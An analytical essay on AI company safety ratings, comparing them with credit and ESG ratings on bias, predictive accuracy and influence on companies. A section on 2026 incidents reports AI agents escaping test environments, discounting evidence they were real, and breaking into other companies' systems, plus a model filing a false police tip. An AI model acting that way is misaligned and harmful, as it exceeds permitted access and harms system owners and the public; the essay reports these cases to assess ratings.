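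Several of the seven experts have campaigned on AI too. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Among the others, Robert Trager advises government and industry leaders, and Yi Zeng runs an AI safety institute in Beijing while the panel grades three Chinese companies. Since the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't check whether the campaigners grade more harshly or whether anyone favours companies from their own country.

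General harshness would affect the grades more than the ranking. If an expert marks every company down by half a grade because they believe the whole industry is reckless, the order stays the same. A rater's connection to one company, however, can change that company's rank. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015, which might suggest a reason to favor xAI. But the panel gave xAI an F, and other raters also scored it poorly, so it is hard to argue that the institute was either protecting the company or singling it out.

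Wanting press attention can also make raters harsher, because journalists are more likely to report a failing grade or a large gap between two companies than a set of similar, middling scores. A rater that sells security testing has a further reason to find problems, since alarming results may bring in customers. Gray Swan could therefore feel pressure both to please the developers that already pay it and to convince everyone else that AI models need its services. We can't tell from these incentives alone which pressure would be stronger.

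### When nobody pays

A rater without income is harder to influence with money, but it is also harder to keep going. AI Lab Watch had no paying customers and depended on one person, Stein-Perlman, and its scores went out of date once he stopped maintaining it.

The latest transparency index took Wan and colleagues a year, and even a small scorecard needs someone to read new policies, check news reports and correct mistakes. When only one person does this, there may be no colleague to catch errors or question judgements that reflect that person's friendships or opinions.

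Charging readers would seem to align a rater's interests with theirs, but it is difficult to make them pay when anyone can share the result. Suppose a rating costs $500,000 to produce and is worth $10,000 to each of 100 organisations. Its total value is $1 million, so it is worth producing. But if each organisation expects to see the rating for free once the others have paid, too few may contribute. Skreta and Veldkamp found a related problem with credit ratings. Having investors commission them would reduce the bias from ratings shopping, but could cause the market for that information to collapse.

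Most of the AI ratings are free to read, so raters need funding from sources other than readers. Foundations, universities, individual donors and sales of other services can all support a rater, but each source comes with its own interests. A rater with several unrelated sources of income would depend less on any one of them, provided that its donors don't all own shares in the same companies.

### What would count as evidence of bias

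A tie gives a rater a possible motive for bias, but the rater is biased only if it would have scored a company differently on the same evidence without the tie. None of the ties described here shows that an AI rater was biased.

The simplest way to check whether a rater's ties to a company affect its score is to compare that score with those from raters without such ties. This works poorly for AI because the raters cover different subjects and few companies. For example, no other rater in this comparison covers both G42 and its framework, and Gray Swan's and FAR.AI's results could differ because they tested different things.

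Blind rescoring would work better for SaferAI. Outsiders could score the frameworks on the same 65 indicators with company names removed. Suppose their scores were 2 points lower than SaferAI's for most companies, but 6 points lower for G42. The 2 points would mean only that SaferAI was slightly more generous overall. The other 4 could be evidence of favouritism, and removing them would move G42 from 24% to 20%, below Meta's 21%. Researchers would also have to check how much the gap normally varied between companies, since a 4-point difference might be ordinary disagreement. Some scorers might still recognise a framework from its wording.

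When a tie between a rater and a company begins or ends on a known date, researchers could copy the credit and ESG studies by comparing the rater's scores before and after the change, using an unconnected rater to account for any real change in the company. This isn't yet possible for Kolter's roles, because he joined OpenAI's board two years before Gray Swan opened its tracker. If he leaves either position, researchers could check whether OpenAI's results change on Gray Swan's tests but not on other trackers. They would need results for many models from before and after he leaves, ideally on the same test questions.

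## Whether ratings predict what happens

A rater with no conflicts of interest can still be wrong, and so can several raters who agree. To find out how good a rating is, researchers have to compare it with what the rated companies did later. They have made many of these comparisons for credit ratings and a few for ESG ratings, but AI safety ratings are so new that there has been little to compare them with.

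### Checking credit grades against defaults

S&P takes the companies it rates on 1 January each year, groups them by grade and counts how many default by the end of the year. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) gives the averages for 1981 to 2024:

| Grade on 1 January | Companies that defaulted within a year |
|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% |
| A | 0.05% |
| BBB | 0.14% |
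| BB | 0.56% |
| B | 2.93% |
| CCC to C | 26.12% |

The default rate rises at every step down S&P's scale. S&P also calculates a Gini ratio, which is 100% if every company that defaulted had a worse rating than every company that survived, and 0% if the ratings were no better than chance. For example, if a rater orders ten companies by risk and the riskiest and third riskiest default, there are 16 ways to pair a defaulter with a survivor. The rater ranked the defaulter as riskier in 15 of those pairs. The exception is the third riskiest company paired with the second riskiest, which survived, so the ratio is (15 − 1) ÷ 16 = 87.5%. S&P's ratio has averaged 82.9% over one-year periods and 69.2% over seven-year periods.

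Ranking companies by default risk is easier than predicting how many will default. Only 0.25% of B-rated companies defaulted in 2007, but 10.87% did in 2009. Investors could infer from the grade that these companies were riskier than those rated BB, but not how many would default in a given year.

The date of the rating also matters. Of the 130 companies that defaulted in 2024 and had an S&P rating at the start of the year, 97 (75%) were in S&P's lowest category at that point. By the time they defaulted, about 92% were. A rater judged by its last grade before each default would look better than one judged by its January grade, even if both had given the same warnings.

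### When credit raters agreed and were wrong

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold the income from them in slices. The lower slices absorbed the first losses, so the top slice was safe unless a large share of borrowers stopped paying. The main credit raters gave many top slices an AAA. Then house prices fell across the United States, and borrowers throughout the country got into trouble at once. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

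A simplified pool of 100 loans shows how much depended on the assumption that borrowers default independently. Each loan has a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is less than one in ten million. If instead house prices collapse in one year out of 50 and raise every borrower's risk to 30%, the top slice loses money about 2% of the time, even when the risk in other years is slightly below 5% so that the average is unchanged.

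Two raters who assumed independence would both give a AAA rating. Their agreement would reflect that shared assumption, and the fees they earned from issuers gave them little reason to question it.

S&P Global reports that 0.34% of AAA-rated companies have defaulted within five years, compared with 3.49% of AAA-rated structured finance issues, which include mortgage-backed securities. An AAA rating therefore meant about ten times the risk in structured finance. Within each class, lower ratings still generally went with more defaults, so the ratings were much better at ranking risk within a class than at indicating its level.

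AI raters have a shared assumption of their own, since most of them accept what companies publish about themselves.

### ESG ratings and later pollution

In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009) checked KLD's environmental ratings against government records. Their 2007 working paper covers 588 American companies that KLD rated between 1991 and 2003. KLD gave each company a yes or no on seven environmental strengths, such as recycling, and seven concerns, such as hazardous waste. They compared these ratings with toxic emissions, fines and major spills, mostly from two years later. They compared emissions with ratings from the same year, because regulators took two years to release the emissions figures.

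The table shows the difference associated with one extra concern, after allowing for a company's size and industry:

| Outcome | One extra concern | Also allowing for the company's earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of fines | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Chance of a major spill | 16.6% instead of 14.0% | 16.1% instead of 14.0% |

KLD's concerns therefore did help predict these outcomes, although in large part because heavy polluters tend to keep polluting. The total number of strengths predicted none of them. Companies that KLD credited with notably strong pollution prevention had slightly lower emissions and fines, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

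A company's past emissions predicted its later emissions much better than its KLD rating did. Past emissions, together with size, industry and year, accounted for about 83.1% of the variation in later emissions, and adding all 14 of KLD's marks raised this only to 83.2%. Of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to their sales, KLD flagged only 53% for substantial emissions.

Chatterji, Levine and Toffel cite a large body of research in which simple rules based on objective records beat expert judgement, in fields from college admissions to medical diagnosis. They suggest that KLD should have given more weight to past performance and less to its opinion of management.

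That is a concern for AI safety ratings, which give a lot of credit for plans and policies. But the study measured only harms, so it could not have shown whether a company deserved a strength for inventing a cleaner product. It also left out foreign factories and suppliers.

### ESG ratings and later news

Few ESG subjects have records as good as those for pollution. *Stock price reactions to ESG news* (Serafeim and Yoon, 2022) used news coverage instead. The study averaged the ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters, then checked whether companies with higher averages later got better ESG news. Kellogg Insight's *How Useful Are ESG Ratings for Sustainable Investors?* (2021) describes the data, which contained 31,854 observations from 2010 to 2018. Software had scored each one from negative to positive. A factory accident, for example, would count as bad news and a new environmental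 programme as good.

Higher average ratings predicted better news about a company, but the link was much weaker when the raters disagreed about it. One reason may be that when raters disagree widely, at least one of them has probably misjudged the company.

MSCI's ratings predicted the news best. Serafeim and Yoon also tested a hypothetical portfolio that bought companies MSCI rated high and the other two rated lower, and sold those with the opposite pattern. It earned 4.27% a year more than its risks would explain. So when raters disagree, one of them may have information that is lost when the ratings are averaged. But an investor would have needed to know in advance which one, and Serafeim and Yoon had not predicted that before they looked at the results.

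Predicting news is a weaker test of a rating than predicting defaults, because reporters write more about famous companies and may read the ratings before deciding what to cover. Serafeim and Yoon call it only one dimension of a rating's quality.

### What could count as an outcome for AI

Ratings cannot be checked against the catastrophes that worry many AI raters most. Stelling and colleagues note that aviation and other dangerous industries improved by learning from accidents, but learning this way may be impossible if an AI accident is irreversible or global. A long period without a catastrophe would also prove little. If nine companies went ten years without one, those 90 company-years would still be consistent with a risk of about 3.3% per company per year.

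Smaller harms happen more often, but it can be hard to establish who caused them. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes the most serious example. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best grade in its index. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already faced questions about whether its technology had helped to target a school in Iran, where a strike reportedly killed about 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system. If the company doesn't know, a rater can hardly count the strike for or against the company.

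Amodei added that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the index, told Krishan that this is a flaw in the red lines, which restrict kinds of use regardless of the results. This is also why an incident can't be defined as any breach of a company's own policy, since the company with the loosest policy would then have the cleanest record.

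Break-ins by AI agents are easier to study because they leave logs, the owner of the affected system can confirm them, and almost everyone agrees they should not happen.

### The break-ins of 2026

Several companies disclosed such cases within weeks of the July index. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. UK government testers reported another case.

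CNN (2026) covered a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express (2026) covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. The scores in the table all predate the disclosures:

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues | Break-ins disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
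| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | Four, plus the case from UK testers |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | One breakout, affecting three companies |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | One company affected |

The company with the best score in the institute's index had the most break-ins, but three companies are too few to show that the index failed. If Google's breakout counts as three, the order is the exact reverse of what a good safety rating should produce. Three companies can finish in only six orders, though, so chance alone would produce this one a sixth of the time. If Google's breakout counts as one, Google and Meta are tied.

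The difference between four cases and one could also be due to chance. If two companies were equally prone to break-ins, five cases would split at least as unevenly as four to one 37.5% of the time. That figure assumes the cases are independent, but Anthropic's arose in similar circumstances, which probably makes an uneven split more likely.

The companies' exposure wasn't equal either. A developer that runs thousands of hacking tests with a highly capable model has many more chances of a break-in than one that runs a few with a weaker model. It may also be doing more to find out what its models can do, which raters usually reward. Nobody has published how many comparable tests each company ran, so the cases can't be turned into rates.

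The biggest problem is that the table counts disclosures:

disclosed cases = actual cases × share the company finds × share it makes public

A company that has 5 break-ins, finds 80% of them and publishes all the ones it finds will report 4. A company that has 20, finds 10% and publishes half of those will report 1, so it will look safer despite having four times as many break-ins. An empty record might mean that a company's models behaved well, or that nobody checked the logs.

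Even companies that look for cases can take a long time to find one. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Someone who compared companies in August would have missed it. The list of companies is also still growing. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI, too, had disclosed agents that escaped a test environment and hacked other systems.

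The break-ins therefore don't show that the July ratings were wrong. They don't support them either.

### When a rating already includes the incidents

The Future of Life Institute added an indicator for major safety incidents to its index in 2026, which makes it harder to test whether the index predicts such incidents. The next edition can take the break-ins into account. If Anthropic's grade falls as a result, it will match the company's record better, but only because the experts had read about the break-ins before grading.

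A forecast can still fairly use past incidents. KLD's concerns were useful partly because they summarised past pollution. An incident from 2026 can help predict incidents in 2027, as long as nobody also counts it among the events the rating predicted.

The index also gives companies credit for reporting serious incidents to governments and other companies, so a high score may go with more reported incidents even if fewer occur. The new indicator further complicates a comparison with incident counts because it covers both what went wrong and how the company responded. Reviewers noted an incident at Alibaba Cloud that involved "agentic behaviors without permission" but gave the company credit for dealing with it properly. A researcher would need separate scores for the incident and the response for that comparison, and the institute doesn't publish them.

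### Promises and conduct

A default is a broken promise to pay. Safety frameworks are also sets of promises, so researchers could test framework ratings by counting how many promises companies kept.

Grok 4 shows why ratings might be poor predictors of what companies do. xAI launched it in July 2025 without a model card, even though it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. That same month, SaferAI raised xAI's score from 0% to 18%. The score covered only promises, so the missing model card did not make it wrong, but anyone who had taken the higher score as a forecast of more openness would have been misled.

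Many commitments are too vague to test like this. A company that says it "may consider" a pause has kept its word whatever it does. Stelling and colleagues found that such wording often made it difficult to tell whether a company had met its commitment.

Companies can also change or drop a promise before they have to keep it, and a count of broken promises would not include these changes. Nong told Krishan that Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds, but now says only that it would consider pausing if competitors did too. OpenAI attached similar conditions, while Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their pledges.

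Credit raters have dealt with a similar problem. A struggling borrower can avoid missing a payment by persuading its lenders to swap their bonds for new ones worth less. S&P Global Ratings counts this as a default if the borrower is in distress and lenders get materially less than they were promised. Such exchanges made up 59% of defaults in 2024. Similarly, an AI rater could treat a safety promise as broken if a company weakened it when its models were close to the threshold. The rater would have to judge how close the models were and allow for revisions that new evidence justified. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to tell such revisions from broken promises when companies don't explain their changes.

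### What a sound test would need

Researchers would first have to keep the scores from changing, which they could do by using a dated edition of each rating. They could then count only incidents that began after that edition's cut-off for evidence, which was 3 June 2026 for the institute's July index. They couldn't rely on the date an incident was disclosed, because one disclosed in August may have happened in May.

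They would also need to define an incident before seeing the results. A break-in, for example, might be any time an AI system entered a computer system without its owner's permission, regardless of the developer's policy. They would have to decide whether one breakout into three companies counts as one incident or three. People with no connection to the raters could then classify each case without knowing which developer was involved.

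Incident reporting would have to be compulsory, as California and the European Union have begun to make it for some serious incidents. Even then, companies couldn't report incidents they never noticed. To estimate how many they miss, outside testers could stage harmless break-ins and count how many the company's monitoring detected. If it detected eight out of ten, the company's real number of incidents would probably be about a quarter higher than the number it reported.

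The totals would then need adjusting for use:

| | Incidents | Hours of agent use | Incidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 12 | 60 million | 0.2 |
| Company B | 3 | 5 million | 0.6 |

Company A has four times as many incidents as Company B, but its agents cause a third as many per hour of work. An hour of hacking tests is riskier than an hour of editing text, though, so researchers would have to compare similar kinds of work.

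The ratings should also have to predict better than a simple alternative, such as a forecast based only on each company's past incidents and the capability of its models. KLD's ratings looked useful until Chatterji, Levine and Toffel compared them with past emissions as a predictor.

This would take many incidents. Suppose two companies' agents do the same amount of similar work, and one company's incident rate is twice the other's. Researchers would need about 70 incidents in total across the two companies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They could get more cases by including near misses, such as attempted break-ins that a company's safeguards blocked. But a company with better safeguards would block and record more of these, so researchers would have to count all attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

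## What ratings do to the companies rated

An inaccurate rating can still change what a company does. If customers or job applicants believe a score, the company has a reason to raise it, either by becoming safer or by doing whatever else the rater rewards. Researchers have studied both responses among polluting firms and law schools. The record for AI companies covers only about three years, during which new laws, public campaigns and competition were affecting them.

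### How a score can affect a decision

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that some developers took part in the index because customers had asked how transparent their products were. Governments also buy AI, and can ask for the same disclosures in their contracts without passing a law.

A low score can also give employees who already wanted a change something to show their managers. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when reputation affects their recruitment or dealings with regulators. They add that comparing companies can remove an excuse. Once one developer has published detailed danger thresholds, its rivals can't easily argue that doing so is impractical. Investors can sell their shares in a company with a poor rating, but that threat is weaker against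 a private company, as OpenAI still was in late 2025.

Some evidence on these routes comes from Ranking Digital Rights, an index that in 2018 rated 26 large technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Kogen read the index's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 of the companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen concluded that the index had clearly influenced the companies. Interviews are good for finding out how companies made decisions, but they can't measure how much would have changed without the index.

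A company can also raise its score without becoming safer. It might publish a policy that nobody follows, or meet the easiest indicators and ignore the rest. When raters disagree, it can cite the one that scores it highest. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each have claimed second place among the five big American developers, OpenAI by citing SaferAI and Google DeepMind by citing AI Lab Watch.

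### How polluting firms responded

In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred American firms around the time that the ESG rater KLD greatly expanded its coverage. Newly rated firms that got a poor environmental rating cut their toxic emissions more than unrated firms or firms with better ratings did. Chatterji and Toffel had expected the strongest response from firms that could improve cheaply or had the most to gain.

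One alternative explanation is regression to the mean. Suppose a factory usually releases 100 tonnes of a chemical, but releases 130 in a year with an accident. If KLD gives it a poor rating and its releases then return to 100 tonnes, the rating appears to have cut pollution by 23%. An unrated factory with an equally bad year would show the same fall, so the fairest comparison is with unrated firms that had similar records.

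CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's earliest ratings, from the early 1990s, in which firms that KLD rated favourably went on to perform worse. They may have relaxed after getting a good rating. Regression to the mean could also explain the pattern, since some of them may have been at their best when KLD rated them.

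*Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) examines whether firms also respond when a rater covers more of their competitors. It follows 252 American firms from 2000 to 2004, with 854 annual observations. KLD extended its ratings to the 1,000 largest listed companies in 2001 and to the next 2,000 in 2003. It chose them by size, so firms had not volunteered for a rating or attracted one by polluting.

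On average, a firm's emissions were about 6.6% lower for each extra percentage point of its competitors that KLD rated. The response depended on the firm's own rating and its industry:

| Firm's own rating | Less regulated industries | More regulated industries | Less competitive industries | More competitive industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No clear change | Lower emissions | No clear change | Lower emissions |
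| Good, mixed or neutral | Lower emissions | Lower emissions | Lower emissions | Lower emissions |
| Unrated | No clear change | Lower emissions | No clear change | No clear change |

Poorly rated firms, which a rater would most like to influence, responded to their competitors' ratings only where regulation or competition was strong. Only about 70 of the 854 observations followed a poor rating, so this result rests on few cases.

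The 6.6% figure is also hard to take literally. If the effect compounds, rating another 10% of a firm's competitors would roughly halve its emissions. Sharkey and Bromley measured emissions on a logarithmic scale, so a few firms whose emissions fell almost to zero could have strongly affected the average.

Sharkey and Bromley considered whether firms had merely improved their paperwork. If so, ratings should have risen while emissions stayed the same. Reported emissions fell, and so did the share of rated firms with good ratings, from 11.5% to 4.7%. This is only weak evidence against gaming, because KLD added many smaller firms during those years, which may have had fewer strengths to report. Firms also reported their own emissions, although they faced fines for misreporting.

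### How investors and law schools responded

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2022), in *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*, compared what happened before and after MSCI changed companies' ratings. Funds with an ESG strategy reduced their holdings in downgraded companies and bought more of upgraded ones. Share prices fell in the long run after downgrades and rose more slowly and weakly after upgrades. The companies changed their governance practices, which a board can do without new buildings or equipment, but the researchers found no such response in environmental or social practices, or in spending on buildings and equipment.

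American law schools changed more in response to the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. According to Sharkey and Bromley, Espeland and Sauder interviewed administrators, employers and alumni for studies published in 2007 and 2009. The schools at first condemned the rankings, but applicants and employers found them useful, and the schools needed both. The schools turned to activities that would raise their rank, even when the benefit to students was less clear. The interviews explain why the schools gave in, but they can't show how much of the change the rankings caused, because there was no comparison group of unranked schools.

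### When raters reward different things

Unlike law schools, which had one dominant ranking, AI companies face several ratings, and an action that improves a company's score with one rater may not improve its score with another.

Suppose adding firm commitments to its safety framework would cost a company $1.5 million in staff time and lost flexibility. If every customer followed a rater that rewarded the change, the change would bring in $3 million of new business, so the company would make it. If customers were split equally among three raters and only one rewarded the change, it would bring in $1 million and the company would lose money.

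Publishing another research paper on safety might have raised Google DeepMind's score at AI Lab Watch but would earn nothing from SaferAI, which scores only written commitments. *Aggregate Confusion*, by Berg and colleagues, warns that similar mixed signals from ESG ratings discourage companies from improving.

Raters can disagree about a company's overall rank and still encourage it to make the same changes. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI ranked DeepMind differently, but both gave credit for independent audits and for having an executive in charge of risk. DeepMind would have had a reason to adopt both practices whichever rating its customers read.

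### The rise and fall of transparency scores

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the first edition, researchers gathered information that companies had already published. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, sent back provisional scores and let them disclose more before the scores became final.

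Companies used that chance, and the information they made public during the process accounted for 14.2 points of the 2024 average, or about two thirds of the 21-point rise. AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model it had entered, and both AI21 Labs and Writer disclosed the carbon emissions from building their models. The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average (AI21 Labs gained 50 and OpenAI gained one), so changes in who took part explain only about 2 points of the rise.

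It is less clear whether companies improve only if they have been rated before. Bommasani and colleagues took inspiration from a study of face recognition by Raji and Buolamwini. An earlier audit had found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, all three had narrowed these gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as the original three had at first. Industry-wide progress should have helped all five, so the comparison suggests the audit made a difference, though two systems are a small control group.

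The same comparison gives a different result for the transparency index. In 2024, the six newcomers averaged 57.5, only about a point below the eight companies with earlier scores. Taking part seems to have mattered much more than having been scored before. But the newcomers had all volunteered, and they could read the first edition before submitting anything, so the index may already have influenced them.

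The five companies that declined to take part in 2024 would be a more useful comparison. Researchers could score their public documents from both years on the same 100 indicators. If their disclosure rose about as much as the participants' did, customers, regulators or fashion would explain the increase better than the index does. If it stayed level, it would be more likely that the index caused the participants' increase, although companies that volunteer may have been planning to publish more anyway.

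Companies also seemed to choose the points that were easier to earn. Of the 14 developers, 12 described their models' risks and eight demonstrated them, but only five had evaluated unintentional harms and four had evaluated deliberate misuse. Scores for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%, probably because companies feared lawsuits more than a low score.

Companies could also choose which model to enter. Microsoft entered Phi-2, a small model it had released openly. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for each company's most significant model, but they acknowledge that they could not check whether companies complied and that a company might pick its most transparent model instead.

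In 2025, the average fell to about 41. Harder indicators and a change in the mix of companies explain some of the drop. Every company in the 2024 edition had written its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the fall doesn't prove that the earlier progress was fake. AI21 Labs went from 25 in 2023 to 75 in 2024 and then to 66, keeping most of its gain under the harder indicators. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta went from first to last.

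### Why large developers finish in the middle

In 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78 points. A middle group of seven, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies try to avoid particularly low rankings but lack incentives to be highly transparent.

Incentives could easily lead a large developer to do only enough to stay out of the bottom group. Coming last brings bad press and awkward questions from politicians. But a company that already has hundreds of millions of customers may gain few more by coming first, and the disclosures needed to get there could help competitors or people suing over copyright.

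The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses, which often want documentation before they buy, so the pattern could instead come from differences in who their customers are. But Wan and colleagues also class Amazon as focused on businesses, and it finished in the middle. A test of their explanation would be to tell companies their provisional scores and ranks, then see who discloses more before publication. If they are right, large developers close to the bottom should add much more than those safely in the middle.

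### What happened to the institute's advice

Critics of ratings can always find a recommendation that a company ignored, and raters can always find one that it followed. It is fairer to start with the recommendations and check what became of them. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), the institute listed improvements that it thought companies could make "with relatively modest effort", and added one for every company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) shows how several of them turned out:

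| Recommendation, July 2025 | Companies | Situation in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic had published part of its policies; the others had not published theirs |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Neither had one |
| Do more risk assessment and publish it | Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek | Meta had done more; xAI had large gaps; the other two offered little |
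| Publish a concrete plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | All seven | Reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the top three |

Most companies did not do most of what the institute asked. The evidence that the institute influenced companies is strongest, and easiest to trace, on whistleblowing.

OpenAI's policy can't be a result of the index. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says the company published it in October 2024, before the institute released the first edition of the index and after a damaging public row. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned.

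Anthropic's timing fits better. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked it to match OpenAI by publishing its whistleblowing policy. That autumn, Anthropic still had no public policy, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). In its survey answers, which the institute published as *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic said it expected to share more soon. It published a policy in December. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says the policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's safety framework, and that separate, unpublished policies cover other wrongdoing.

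The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, had been running its own campaign since July 2025. More than 35 signatories joined its demand that companies publish their policies. The index may have contributed indirectly, because the public appeal *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cited it as evidence.

New rules probably also played some part in Anthropic's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy, although AIWI calls Anthropic the first AI company to publish one without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law with whistleblower protections, in September 2025. The European Union's code of practice also lists publishing such a policy on a company's website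 as an example of good practice.

Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and xAI all received the same advice from the institute, faced the same campaign and operate under many of the same laws, but only Anthropic published a policy. None of these pressures was enough by itself, and Anthropic may have been more willing from the start. To isolate the index's effect, researchers could compare the graded companies with similar developers that faced the same laws and campaign but that the institute did not grade, such as Microsoft and Amazon. If the graded companies published policies more often, the grades would be a more plausible cause.

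Anthropic gained little from the grade itself. Its governance grade was an A- in July 2025, a B- in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and a B in July 2026. Moving from a B- to a B in one of six categories adds only 0.05 to the overall score.

OpenAI later updated its own whistleblower policy. *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, in The Information, reported that the change could put pressure on other companies. This looks like the kind of competition Sharkey and Bromley had in mind. The same article said that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, and that one unnamed company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

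A published policy may also change little inside the company. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers found the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero in areas such as investigation standards and quality checks.

SaferAI's score for xAI rose from 0% to 18% by July 2025, but here too it is unclear whether being rated caused the rise. xAI had written a safety framework by then, but so had many companies that promised one at the Seoul summit, and SaferAI had changed its method. Scoring xAI's old and new documents by the same method would show how much its commitments had improved. To tell whether the rating contributed, researchers would also need to compare that improvement with the improvement at companies that made the same promise but weren't rated.

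### Companies that objected or stopped answering

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios in July 2026 that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He said more than half had answered it, whereas there had been little or no interest in its early days. Five of nine companies answered that edition, but five of eight had answered the previous one, so participation had not grown since December.

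xAI had answered in earlier editions and stopped in 2026. It might have decided that cooperating was pointless after two D grades. It might also have had nobody to fill in the form, since reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Researchers could check whether xAI stopped answering other voluntary requests at the same time. The transparency index offers a hint that its reluctance was not only about the institute's grades, because xAI submitted no report in 2024 or 2025 either.

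After finishing last, Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which let customers add the safety controls that suit them. It also argued that it is risky in itself for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

The complaint has some basis, because one indicator covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder once anyone can download the model. But a company that releases its models openly can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had published neither. It also finished in the bottom group of the 2025 transparency index, even though developers of open models tended to do better than others.

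### Weaker promises to pause

The clearest sign of how little ratings can restrain a company is that the institute's four highest-graded companies in July 2026 had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause. One of the institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in December 2025 to a B- in July 2026, although in between it had replaced the framework with one that made a weaker promise. Reviewers liked the new framework's detailed thresholds and provisions for outside review. Because the grade is an average, these strengths could make up for the weaker promise. Nothing suggests that Anthropic added them for that purpose, but another company could conclude that it can give up a demanding commitment and still improve its grade.

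Ratings are unlikely to have caused the retreat, since SaferAI rewards firm commitments and the institute's reviewers criticised the change. Competition is a more plausible explanation, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to rivals, and several of the new conditions depend on what competitors do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all three made their support conditional on leading companies in several countries stopping together, on terms outsiders could verify.

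The law may have contributed too. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. If the law was the main cause, companies would have weakened their promises mostly after lawmakers passed SB 53 in September 2025, and would have weakened enforceable promises more than those made in blog posts or interviews. If competition was the main cause, companies would have weakened their promises soon after a rival caught up with them, whether or not a law applied.

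A rating's effect would be easiest to see within a single framework. Suppose SaferAI publishes its indicators, and over the next year companies strengthen 30% of the commitments it scores and 20% of similar ones it doesn't. Laws and competition affect both groups, so the 10-point difference is a better estimate of SaferAI's influence than the 30%. That estimate could still be too high, because lawmakers and raters often care about the same commitments.

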